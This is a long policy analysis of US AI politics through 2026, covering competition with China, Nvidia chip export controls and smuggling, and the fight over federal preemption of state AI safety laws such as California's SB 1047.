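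Senators and witnesses cited rivalry and inevitability more often against a pause than against rules in general. Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared AI to a gold rush. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned the subcommittee of grave threats to national security from AI within two to three years, but also argued that pausing in America would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values." Abiri quotes this testimony as an example of how safety warnings can become a reason to go faster. Altman, however, had told the same subcommittee in May that the government should license the most powerful models. In September Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed an independent body to license them, even though both had repeatedly heard the China argument. Congress did not act on the proposal.

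### Is China racing?

Whether China is racing depends on what the race is for. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes the "dominance doctrine," the belief behind a race to build the strongest model. It holds that AI systems will take over the work of improving AI, so the leader's advantage will grow until nobody can catch up. The leader could then use its systems to design weapons that disable a rival's defenses, perhaps even its nuclear forces, at little cost. The leader would also have to keep control of a system far more capable than any human, which many experts doubt is possible. Countries can also compete to sell AI and put it to use in factories, hospitals and armies. There, a country can be behind in one industry and ahead in another, and a lead of a few months matters much less.

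Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has described the idea that China is racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote this conclusion in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and largely agree with it. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and note that the United States has loosened its limits on selling chips to China. The clearest official call for such a race came in 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. It recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build AI that could match humans at most mental work.

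Arbel and Tokson add that believing in a race can start one. If each country treats the other's spending as preparation for an attack, each will spend more, and the new spending will seem to confirm the fear. This argument would apply even if both governments had been merely cautious at the start, and it does not assume that China is innocent.

Abiri also criticizes the race argument, but thinks Beijing makes a version of it too. President Xi Jinping told Communist Party leaders in 2018 to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies," and in 2025 called AI a strategic technology. In July 2023 China dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules for AI systems like ChatGPT, apparently to help its companies, though it kept strict controls on political content. Abiri admits this evidence is circumstantial, because Chinese officials do not debate policy in public.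 The evidence is at least as consistent with a government that wants a strong AI industry as with one that is trying to build superintelligence first.

The strongest evidence of a security threat is what China's armed forces do with AI. China's government wrote in its 2019 defense white paper that warfare was becoming "intelligentized," meaning reliant on AI. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Llama, a model that the American company Meta had released for anyone to download, into a tool for military intelligence. An army can benefit from such tools without having the world's best model. The example also suggests that China's military may gain more from American companies' open release of models than from rules on those companies.

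Some Chinese companies say they want to build the most powerful AI systems possible. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba and Meta among the companies aiming at superintelligence. It is unclear whether the Chinese government shares that goal. Chinese companies may talk about superintelligence for the same reason American ones do, to attract money and talent.

The gap between American and Chinese models is small. Abiri argues against the idea of a lasting advantage by citing a shrinking American lead on a widely used chatbot ranking. On one test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year. But a test stops separating models once they all get nearly everything right, so a gap measured in months is more informative. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best downloadable Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months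 behind the best publicly available models in December 2026. In October, the research group Epoch AI had put the gap at six to seven months in cybersecurity, where a lead matters more for defense. The real gap is probably larger, because American companies also have stronger models that they have not released.

China has stayed this close with far fewer resources. In the spring of 2025, the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China. Private investors put $109 billion into American AI companies in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China. Ó hÉigeartaigh's side can read this gap as evidence that China is not making an all-out effort. But China can't buy all the chips it wants, and the investment figures leave out government money. A country that is not trying to win would look much the same from outside as one that is short of chips, so these figures are not enough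 to determine what China intends.

China's recent plans emphasize widespread use of AI more than having the single best model. In August 2025, the State Council set targets for adoption of AI devices and agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. This is the same kind of goal as the industry targets of 2017. It is strong evidence that China is competing over adoption but much weaker evidence that it is racing to superintelligence. Americans often cite Chinese industrial plans as proof of both.

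A rule can affect one of these competitions and barely affect the other. If the real competition is over putting existing models to use, a limit on the largest training runs would do the United States little harm, while a privacy or liability rule that slowed the adoption of AI in hospitals and factories could do more. If the dominance doctrine is right, the limit on training would be the dangerous rule, unless the companies could not control what they were racing to build.

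## AI chip exports: when sales and security point in opposite directions

China is short of advanced AI chips partly because the United States has restricted their sale since October 2022. Companies and politicians on both sides of the debate over these controls say they want the United States to be richer and safer than it would be if China led in AI. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, says selling chips abroad is the way to achieve both. Its opponents, including some of its biggest customers, would rather keep the chips in the United States.

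### What the chips do and how the rules measure them

A language model consists of billions of numbers, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model predicts text well. Most of this work is multiplication, which thousands of chips can share if the chips and the links between them are fast. When a finished model produces text, the chips have to keep fetching those numbers from memory, so fast memory often matters more than a fast processor. A company with too few chips trains fewer models, runs fewer experiments and serves fewer customers.

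The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, rates chips by "total processing performance." This is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its rating is:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

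Since late 2023, companies have needed a license to send China a data-center chip with a performance rating of 4,800 or higher. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under that limit, at 2,368, but gave it faster memory than the much more powerful H100. The H20 is therefore poor for training models but quite good for running them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, have ratings of about 36,000.

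### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first rules on October 7, 2022, covering advanced chips, supercomputers and chip-making equipment (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). A chip needed a license only if both its processor and its links to other chips were fast. Nvidia slowed the links on two of its chips and kept selling them to China as the A800 and H800. A year later BIS dropped the link-speed test, which brought both chips under the controls, and extended the controls to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. In December 2024 it added more equipment and the fast memory that AI chips need (BIS, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, 2024).

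In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system that let close allies buy chips freely, capped sales to most other countries, and kept China cut off. The rule aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying buyers who accepted security conditions, according to the trade-law summary *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Chip companies and friendly governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

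The administration's policy on China changed faster. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that even the H20 needed a license, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. In July it reversed the decision, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Critics pointed out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Then in December President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, with almost seven times the H20's rating, if the government got 25 percent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January 2026 by replacing the bureau's presumption of denial for such licenses with case-by-case review. The payments gave the government a financial reason to approve sales that it was supposed to judge on security grounds.

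Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could still rent time on one in a country such as Malaysia. A new rule requires a license for chips going to data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is a combined performance rating of 12 million, or roughly 760 H200s, so small Chinese customers can still rent. The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for many American buyers. Data centers that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days to get a license.

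BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the rule an economic purpose, promoting "the global adoption of American technology," and a security purpose, keeping sensitive technology from rivals. It also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is odd because BIS issues such rules.

### Nvidia's case for selling

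Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, defends chip exports on both economic and security grounds. In his December 2026 testimony to the Senate (*Statement of Jensen Huang*), he wrote that winning the AI competition is "imperative for our national security and our economic prosperity" and that the country does best when the world builds its AI on American technology. Nvidia and its allies give three reasons why sales to China serve this goal. Foreign revenue pays for American research. Programmers who learn Nvidia's software, CUDA, tend to keep buying the chips that run it. And a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, which can use the money to improve its chips and compete with Nvidia elsewhere.

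The claim about research is the weakest. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia earned about $17 billion in China, 13 percent of its revenue. It spent about $13 billion on research and made a profit of $73 billion. Nvidia could have lost all its Chinese sales that year without cutting its research budget, though its profit would have fallen.

The argument about software and Huawei is more serious, and it resembles American encryption companies' warning in the 1990s about foreign suppliers. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, put the argument crudely in July 2025 when he said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. But Beijing soon discouraged its companies from buying the H20, which suggests that it would back Huawei whatever the United States sold. Chinese companies, however, have gone to great trouble to get Nvidia chips, so they evidently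 don't think Huawei's are as good. Selling to them would probably slow Huawei's growth somewhat but give Chinese AI developers better chips in the meantime. Nvidia and its critics disagree mainly about how to weigh those two effects.

Some conservatives side with Nvidia. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that lawmakers should keep chip controls out of the annual defense bill because the controls would harm the industry.

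### The case for controls, and for American buyers first

Supporters of the controls argue that chips are the one important thing China lacks. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that China had plenty of engineers and was adding far more electricity generation than the United States. In his written statement, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), he called access to chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. He said the best American-designed chips were around four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that companies made far more of them, "likely by two orders of magnitude."

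The second figure looks high if it refers to the number of chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. A hundred times that would be 20 million, but Huang said in October that Nvidia had shipped six million of its newest processors in the previous four quarters. The gap in total computing power was larger than the gap in numbers, because each American chip could do more.

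Chhabra also disputes the idea that sales would make China dependent. He compares AI to 5G networks, where he says foreign technology filled the gaps in China's supply chain until Chinese companies were strong enough to push Western ones out. Chhabra helped lead technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, so he is partly defending controls he worked on.

The GAIN AI Act of 2025 added an economic argument to this security case. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored it with the support of Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat. Before exporting advanced chips to China or another country of concern, a seller would have had to show that it had first offered them to American customers. Supporters could promise both to keep chips from the Chinese military and to get them sooner to American startups and cloud companies.

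The economic argument for the bill depends on chips being scarce. If factories can make only a fixed number of chips and Americans would buy them all, each chip sent to China is one that an American company has to wait for. If there are enough chips for everyone, giving Americans first refusal changes little, and the bill can be justified only on security grounds. Nvidia said it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones and that the bill solved a problem that did not exist. Huang called the bill worse for the country than the diffusion rule.

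Microsoft endorsed GAIN, and Amazon's cloud business reportedly supported it in private. Both buy huge quantities of Nvidia's chips. In Yandle's terms, the two companies were the bootleggers and the senators worried about China's army were the Baptists. Chip makers and their customers also disagreed in the 1980s, when American computer makers opposed a trade restriction because it raised their costs, whereas the restriction in GAIN would have helped customers such as Microsoft and Amazon.

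The Senate passed GAIN in October 2025 as part of its defense bill. Nvidia then led a lobbying campaign, backed by the White House, that got it removed from the final version, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). A version of the idea survived in the H200 rule published in the Federal Register the next month. Under that rule, exports must not divert factory capacity from American customers, and China's shipments of a chip may not exceed half of what American users receive. Banks's office claims credit for these conditions in an announcement published by the Indiana radio station WBIW as *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026). The conditions protected American buyers, but they were part of a decision to sell China better chips, which the bill's security-minded supporters did not want.

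### Who is on each side

The dispute divides both the Republican Party and the technology industry.

| Group | Position | What it stands to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Wants to sell widely abroad; fought GAIN | Sales in China, and influence over which software developers use |
| Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business | Supported GAIN | Earlier delivery of scarce chips |
| Anthropic | Wants stricter controls on chips and chip-making equipment | Weaker Chinese competitors, and more chips for American buyers |
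| Trump White House | Helped defeat GAIN and allowed H200 sales, then restricted rented access | A share of sales revenue, and something to offer Beijing in trade talks |
| Banks, Warren and their allies in Congress | Want limits written into law | Credit for being tough on China |

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this debate. It competes with Chinese companies that give away capable models, and it needs enormous numbers of chips. Chhabra accused Chinese labs of training their models to imitate American ones, which would let them benefit from research that Anthropic and others had paid for. Two of Anthropic's largest investors, Amazon and Google, also design AI chips that compete with Nvidia's.

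But Anthropic has also taken positions that cost it money. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they are located. It also kept calling for stricter controls after Nvidia agreed that November to invest up to $10 billion in it. Its motives are probably mixed, but its claims about the chip gap, like Kessler's, can be checked against other people's figures.

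### The Huang hearing and the defense bill

On December 3, 2026, Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. He had recently lost his job and been reinstated after reports about his personal life. The reports included a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company. American officials suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang said he had not believed she was a spy and had never given her confidential information. Prosecutors are examining whether Megaspeed helped smuggle Nvidia products to China, which the company denies.

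Huang told the committee that, "regretfully," he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that this was the first time he had acknowledged it. In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reported that he now blamed a "very complicated" supply chain and maintained that Nvidia had followed the law. In his written statement, he said that no company could stop smuggling alone and described new compliance posts and software for detecting diverted chips.

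He did not say how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. Chris McGuire, a specialist in China and technology who supports stricter controls, considers that the most important unanswered question. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), he writes that Megaspeed had no customers and only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, but later bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. At roughly $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $1 billion buys 25,000 chips. That is an eighth of the number Kessler thought Huawei could make in 2025, and the Nvidia chips are much better. But some of Megaspeed's chips may have stayed in Southeast Asia, where renting them to Chinese companies was not yet restricted.

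Huang also made a concession that drew less attention. He wrote in his statement that the United States should always get the best chips before anyone else, and in larger numbers. This is close to the principle behind GAIN, which Nvidia had worked to defeat a year earlier, but he endorsed it as a goal, not as a condition for an export license.

Senators of both parties were harsh with Huang. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the committee, said, "Profit will never come before patriotism." Warren accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit and asked why the government had let him (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the committee had also authorized a subpoena for Lutnick if he did not agree to appear on December 17.

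By December 9, three export-control measures were in the House's final version of the defense bill, and The Business Times expected Congress to pass them within days:

- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. For less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify that exports would not reduce American supply.
- The Chip Security Act would require location checks on certain chips.
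- The MATCH Act would tighten controls on chip-making equipment, including machines from the Dutch company ASML.

Scott had not signaled support for the measures until the day of the hearing (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The scandal plainly helped the measures get further than GAIN, but it was not the only reason. Lawmakers had moved to put all three in the defense bill in July, when Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Banks also presented Overwatch as writing Trump's existing policy into law. Republicans could vote for it without opposing the president, and Nvidia would lose only sales that the administration already refused to allow.

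### Do the controls slow Chinese labs?

The people running Chinese labs have said that chip export controls hold them back. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. Chhabra adds that President Xi Jinping admitted in April 2025 to shortcomings in "key core technologies," though the phrase could refer to much besides chips.

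Skeptics of the controls point to the success of DeepSeek, which trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 H800s, chips with slowed links, and wrote unusually efficient code to compensate. This is good evidence that the first version of the rules was badly drawn, since Nvidia had sold the H800 legally until late 2023, but weaker evidence about later versions. It also suggests that controls can push engineers to do more with fewer chips, and that some of that improvement lasts even if the controls end.

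If chips matter so much, it is surprising that Chinese models are only months behind. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Making up a tenfold disadvantage, which is roughly what China had in the spring of 2025, takes 3.3 halvings:

3.3 × 8 months ≈ 26 months

The measured gap in late 2026 was three to seven months, depending on the test. The calculation is crude, because a country with a tenth of the chips can still concentrate them on one training run and progress may now be faster than in 2024. Chinese labs have also learned from published research, imitated American models and rented restricted chips abroad. The chip shortage may limit how many people and businesses can use Chinese models more than it limits how good the best one is.

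Smuggling complicates both sides' arguments. It shows that chips reach China despite the controls, which supports Nvidia's claim that the controls cost American companies sales without keeping the chips out. But nobody would pay smugglers if Chinese chips were just as good. The controls have probably slowed Chinese companies, but nobody has measured well by how much, and the evidence since 2022 comes from controls with large gaps. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent the chips it was barred from buying. Even now, as McGuire points out, the rules do not stop Chinese firms inside the United States from buying AI chips.

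Chhabra told senators that the right question about export controls was "where would we be in the AI competition with the CCP without them?" Nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, which also makes it hard to test Nvidia's forecast that they will make Huawei a world leader. But that forecast will become easier to check. If Huawei starts winning large orders outside China from customers who could have bought Nvidia's chips, Huang will have been right about an important part of it.

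### Why opponents of regulation accept chip controls

In the same speech, Scott praised risk-takers and free markets and demanded that the door to China be "slammed shut." Many politicians who oppose AI regulation see no contradiction in supporting chip controls, because the controls are meant to make a Chinese lead less likely, while a safety rule for American developers might make one more likely.

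Chip export limits also hurt different people than domestic AI rules do. A domestic rule affects every American company that builds or uses the models it covers, while a ban on selling chips to China mainly hurts a few sellers and Chinese buyers, who can't vote in American elections. Some American companies even benefit from export limits, as Microsoft would have from the GAIN AI Act. The politics changed when the limits did more harm to friendly countries and to American sales there. Ted Cruz, who wants few rules on American AI companies, opposed the diffusion rule because it would have limited what they could sell to the rest of the world.

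Even so, Americans bear some of the cost. Lam Research, an American maker of chip-making equipment, got 42 percent of its revenue from China in its 2024 fiscal year. In October 2025 Beijing announced broad limits on exports of rare earths, metals that American carmakers and weapons makers need, then suspended the limits in a trade truce. Voters can trace these costs to a chip rule less easily than they could trace a higher price or the loss of a product they use.

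Chip controls also appeal to people who want to slow AI at home, since American companies could slow down more safely if China could not easily overtake them. Warren told the hearing that she wanted to rein in AI development, but that "no matter your view of AI regulation generally," nobody she had met wanted the Chinese military to use American AI. She and Scott could agree on where Nvidia sells its chips even if they disagreed about what American companies should be allowed to build with them.

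## State AI laws and the attempts to override them, 2024–2026

States can regulate how companies behave inside their borders, though they have no say in where Nvidia sells its chips. Since 2024 they have passed many of the AI rules that Congress has not. The White House and much of the AI industry responded by seeking preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. They argued that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies and let China catch up. Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress throughout 2025 and 2026, yet by December 2026 Congress had not passed preemption in any form.

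### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The bill covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train, and probably no model then on sale was that large. Developers would have had to protect such a model from theft, be able to shut it down, follow a written safety plan and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. They would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm," such as a biological weapon that caused mass deaths or a cyberattack that did $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules.

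OpenAI opposed the bill on both economic and national-security grounds. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He argued that AI was so important to American competitiveness and national security that it should be governed by federal rules, not "a patchwork of state laws." Some investors raised competition with China more directly. They feared that American companies would stop releasing models for anyone to download, because they could be liable for how others used them, and that programmers would switch to Chinese models. Eight California Democrats in Congress also asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill.

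Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, so moving to Texas would not exempt a company from it. This was a good answer to the threat that companies would leave, but it did not address the claim that the bill would slow them down.

The bill's supporters also made a security argument. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI center, endorsed it. So did Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, who worried that an adversary might steal a powerful model. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, signed a letter calling the bill "remarkably light-touch" given the risks. After Wiener softened the bill, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

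Both houses of the legislature passed SB 1047 by wide margins, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he noted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned against holding back innovation. But his main objection was that the bill regulated models by size. He wrote that small, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security." He did not mention China, and he said California might well have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

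A year later Newsom signed a weaker law, SB 53. It makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns, but it does not require outside audits. The economic argument helped stop the earlier bill and shape its replacement, but it did not keep California from regulating frontier AI.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to President Trump's tax and spending bill. The House passed the bill by one vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she hadn't known the moratorium was in it and would have voted no if she had.

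Republican leaders chose the tax bill because the Senate could pass it with a simple majority, whereas most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Senate rules require everything in such a bill to affect the federal budget, so Ted Cruz made the moratorium a condition for federal funding. A state that wanted a share of a new $500 million fund for broadband and AI infrastructure would have to stop enforcing its AI laws.

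Supporters again combined economic and security claims. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said a single standard would end the chaos of 50 state laws and free companies to build technology for the military. Altman had told Cruz's committee he could hardly imagine complying with 50 sets of rules.

Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to drop the moratorium, and 40 attorneys general from both parties had already done the same. Josh Hawley opposed it in the Senate. The most important defector was Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. In late June she and Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on artists' voices and likenesses, provided those laws did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.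 Critics pointed out that the condition might cancel the exemptions. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later, saying the provision could let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives."

Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. The opposition was smaller than the margin suggests, because Cruz knew by then that he had lost and voted with the majority. No recorded vote shows how many senators would have supported the five-year version if Blackburn had continued to support it.

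### The defense bill and the executive order

That November, House Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defense authorization bill, as Congress had done with SEMATECH. Trump combined the economic and national-security arguments in a social media post, saying that state overregulation threatened the investment behind American growth and that without one federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race."

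Republican governors objected again. Ron DeSantis of Florida called preemption "a subsidy to Big Tech" that would keep states from protecting children and from limiting data centers' use of power and water. In early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the defense bill was not the right place for preemption, and the final text left it out.

Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. In it, he described the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and criticized "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes." A president cannot cancel a state law, so the order put indirect pressure on states. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal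 broadband money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would leave state child-safety laws alone, a concession to people like Blackburn.

States kept passing AI laws anyway. Later that month, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, a frontier safety law similar to California's. Connecticut passed a broad AI law in 2026, which its governor signed after the trade group CCIA asked him to veto it.

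### A conservative case against preemption

Five days after the order, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank with close ties to the Republican Party, published *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* by one of its researchers, Dorsey (2025). She wants America to win the AI race and accepts that a patchwork of state laws might hold companies back. But she defines winning as getting people to use AI, not developing it first. China's government can order its people to adopt AI, whereas Americans have to be persuaded. In China 83 percent of people think AI products do more good than harm, compared with 39 percent in the United States.

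From this Dorsey builds an economic argument for regulation:

1. AI will raise productivity only if businesses and workers use it.
2. People who don't trust AI won't use it.
3. Rules would increase trust, since 81 percent of respondents in one survey said laws on responsible use would make them more willing to trust AI.
4. Removing state rules without replacing them would therefore slow adoption, and China would gain.

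The second and third steps are weak. Polls about trust are a poor guide to what people do, and hundreds of millions of people started using chatbots before most of these laws existed. Dorsey also cites a 66 percent gain in worker productivity from generative AI, but that figure is an average of a few studies of particular tasks, not an estimate for the whole economy. She argues more convincingly that the race does not require Congress to leave people unprotected while it works out a national standard.

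Her other objections do not depend on China. States were adding protections against chatbots that encouraged self-harm or produced sexual material for minors, and a bare override would have canceled them. She compares preemption to Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from most liability for what users post, which she says left social media companies unaccountable. She warned Republicans that it was "not a winning message" to tell voters that beating China meant giving up state rules affecting electricity prices, job security and children. A poll she cites found 57 percent of Americans against putting preemption in the defense bill and 19 percent in favor.

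Dorsey accepts preemption but wants Congress to pass federal standards first and then override the state laws that conflict with them. Other conservatives opposed preemption itself because they thought states should keep the power to govern themselves.

### What a patchwork costs

The industry bases its economic case on the number of state laws and the cost of following them. Trevor Wagener, CCIA's chief economist, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. He estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast, which notes that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

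The $600 billion is not an estimate of compliance costs. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects because companies would adopt AI faster. Federal taxes take roughly 17 percent of American output, so the extra output must be about:

$561 billion ÷ 0.17 ≈ $3.3 trillion

That is nearly 1 percent of the country's likely output over the period. State laws could do that much damage only if they greatly slowed AI adoption across the whole economy. Most of the 131 laws are much narrower, and many deal with subjects such as faked sexual images or government agencies' own use of AI.

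Privacy law offers better evidence on compliance costs. ITIF, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, estimated in 2022 that 50 different state privacy laws could cost the economy more than $1 trillion over ten years, including at least $200 billion for small businesses. Consultants for California's attorney general estimated in 2019 that complying with the state's privacy law would initially cost a company with fewer than 20 employees about $50,000 and one with more than 500 about $2 million. That is more than $2,500 per employee for the small company, but about $200 per employee for a company with 10,000 employees, which supports Cruz's warning that a patchwork favors big companies.

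The complaint that regulation burdens small companies does not apply to every AI law. California's frontier safety law puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who can easily afford to publish a safety plan. The complaint better fits broader laws like Colorado's 2024 law, which covered any business that used AI to help make important decisions, such as whom to hire. The state's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed it with reservations, asked Congress for a national standard, and later approved a delay.

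Even for the largest companies, there is a good case for a single national rule on how developers build models. A company trains a model once for the whole country, so the strictest state effectively sets the rule for everyone. The company can much more easily follow different state rules on how customers use the model.

### The Obernolte–Trahan bill

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden for three years state laws on the development of AI models, but left states free to regulate their use. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law on disclosing training data. It would also have "federalized" the frontier safety laws of California,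 New York and Illinois.

Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft included federal rules. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish plans for handling "catastrophic risk," defined as a foreseeable danger of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. Licensed outside organizations would have audited the developers, who would have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. The draft's Republican sponsor proposed these audits less than two years after Newsom vetoed a bill that required outside audits. One of the draft's backers, Scott Peters, was among the eight California Democrats who had asked for that veto.

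*Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, shows that the draft's supporters combined economic and security arguments in different ways. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, used security as a reason to override the states, warning against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws." Trahan, who did not mention China, used it as a reason to regulate the companies. She began with the threats that AI itself posed to national security, safety and jobs, and promised to meet them "without smothering American innovation."

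The draft met most of Dorsey's objection by pairing preemption with federal standards, but it still faced opposition. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). NetChoice, a technology trade group, said the audits could expose companies' trade secrets. The presidents of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union gave the bill a "hard no" and called it a giveaway to AI companies at workers' expense. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads the group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that it turned the existing floor for state laws into a ceiling. The White House was wary of putting strict requirements on companies (Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026)).

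On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold Wiener had used in SB 1047. It would bar states from imposing new duties to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The sponsors still said they wanted to avoid a patchwork and keep the United States the global leader in AI, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

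### Leading the Future and its opponents

AI companies and their investors also tried to elect friendly members of Congress. In August 2025 they launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that can spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The network supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. It started with about $100 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were among the largest donors.

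A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that none of the money went to elections. Public First also supports export controls on AI chips, so it too can say it is trying to beat China.

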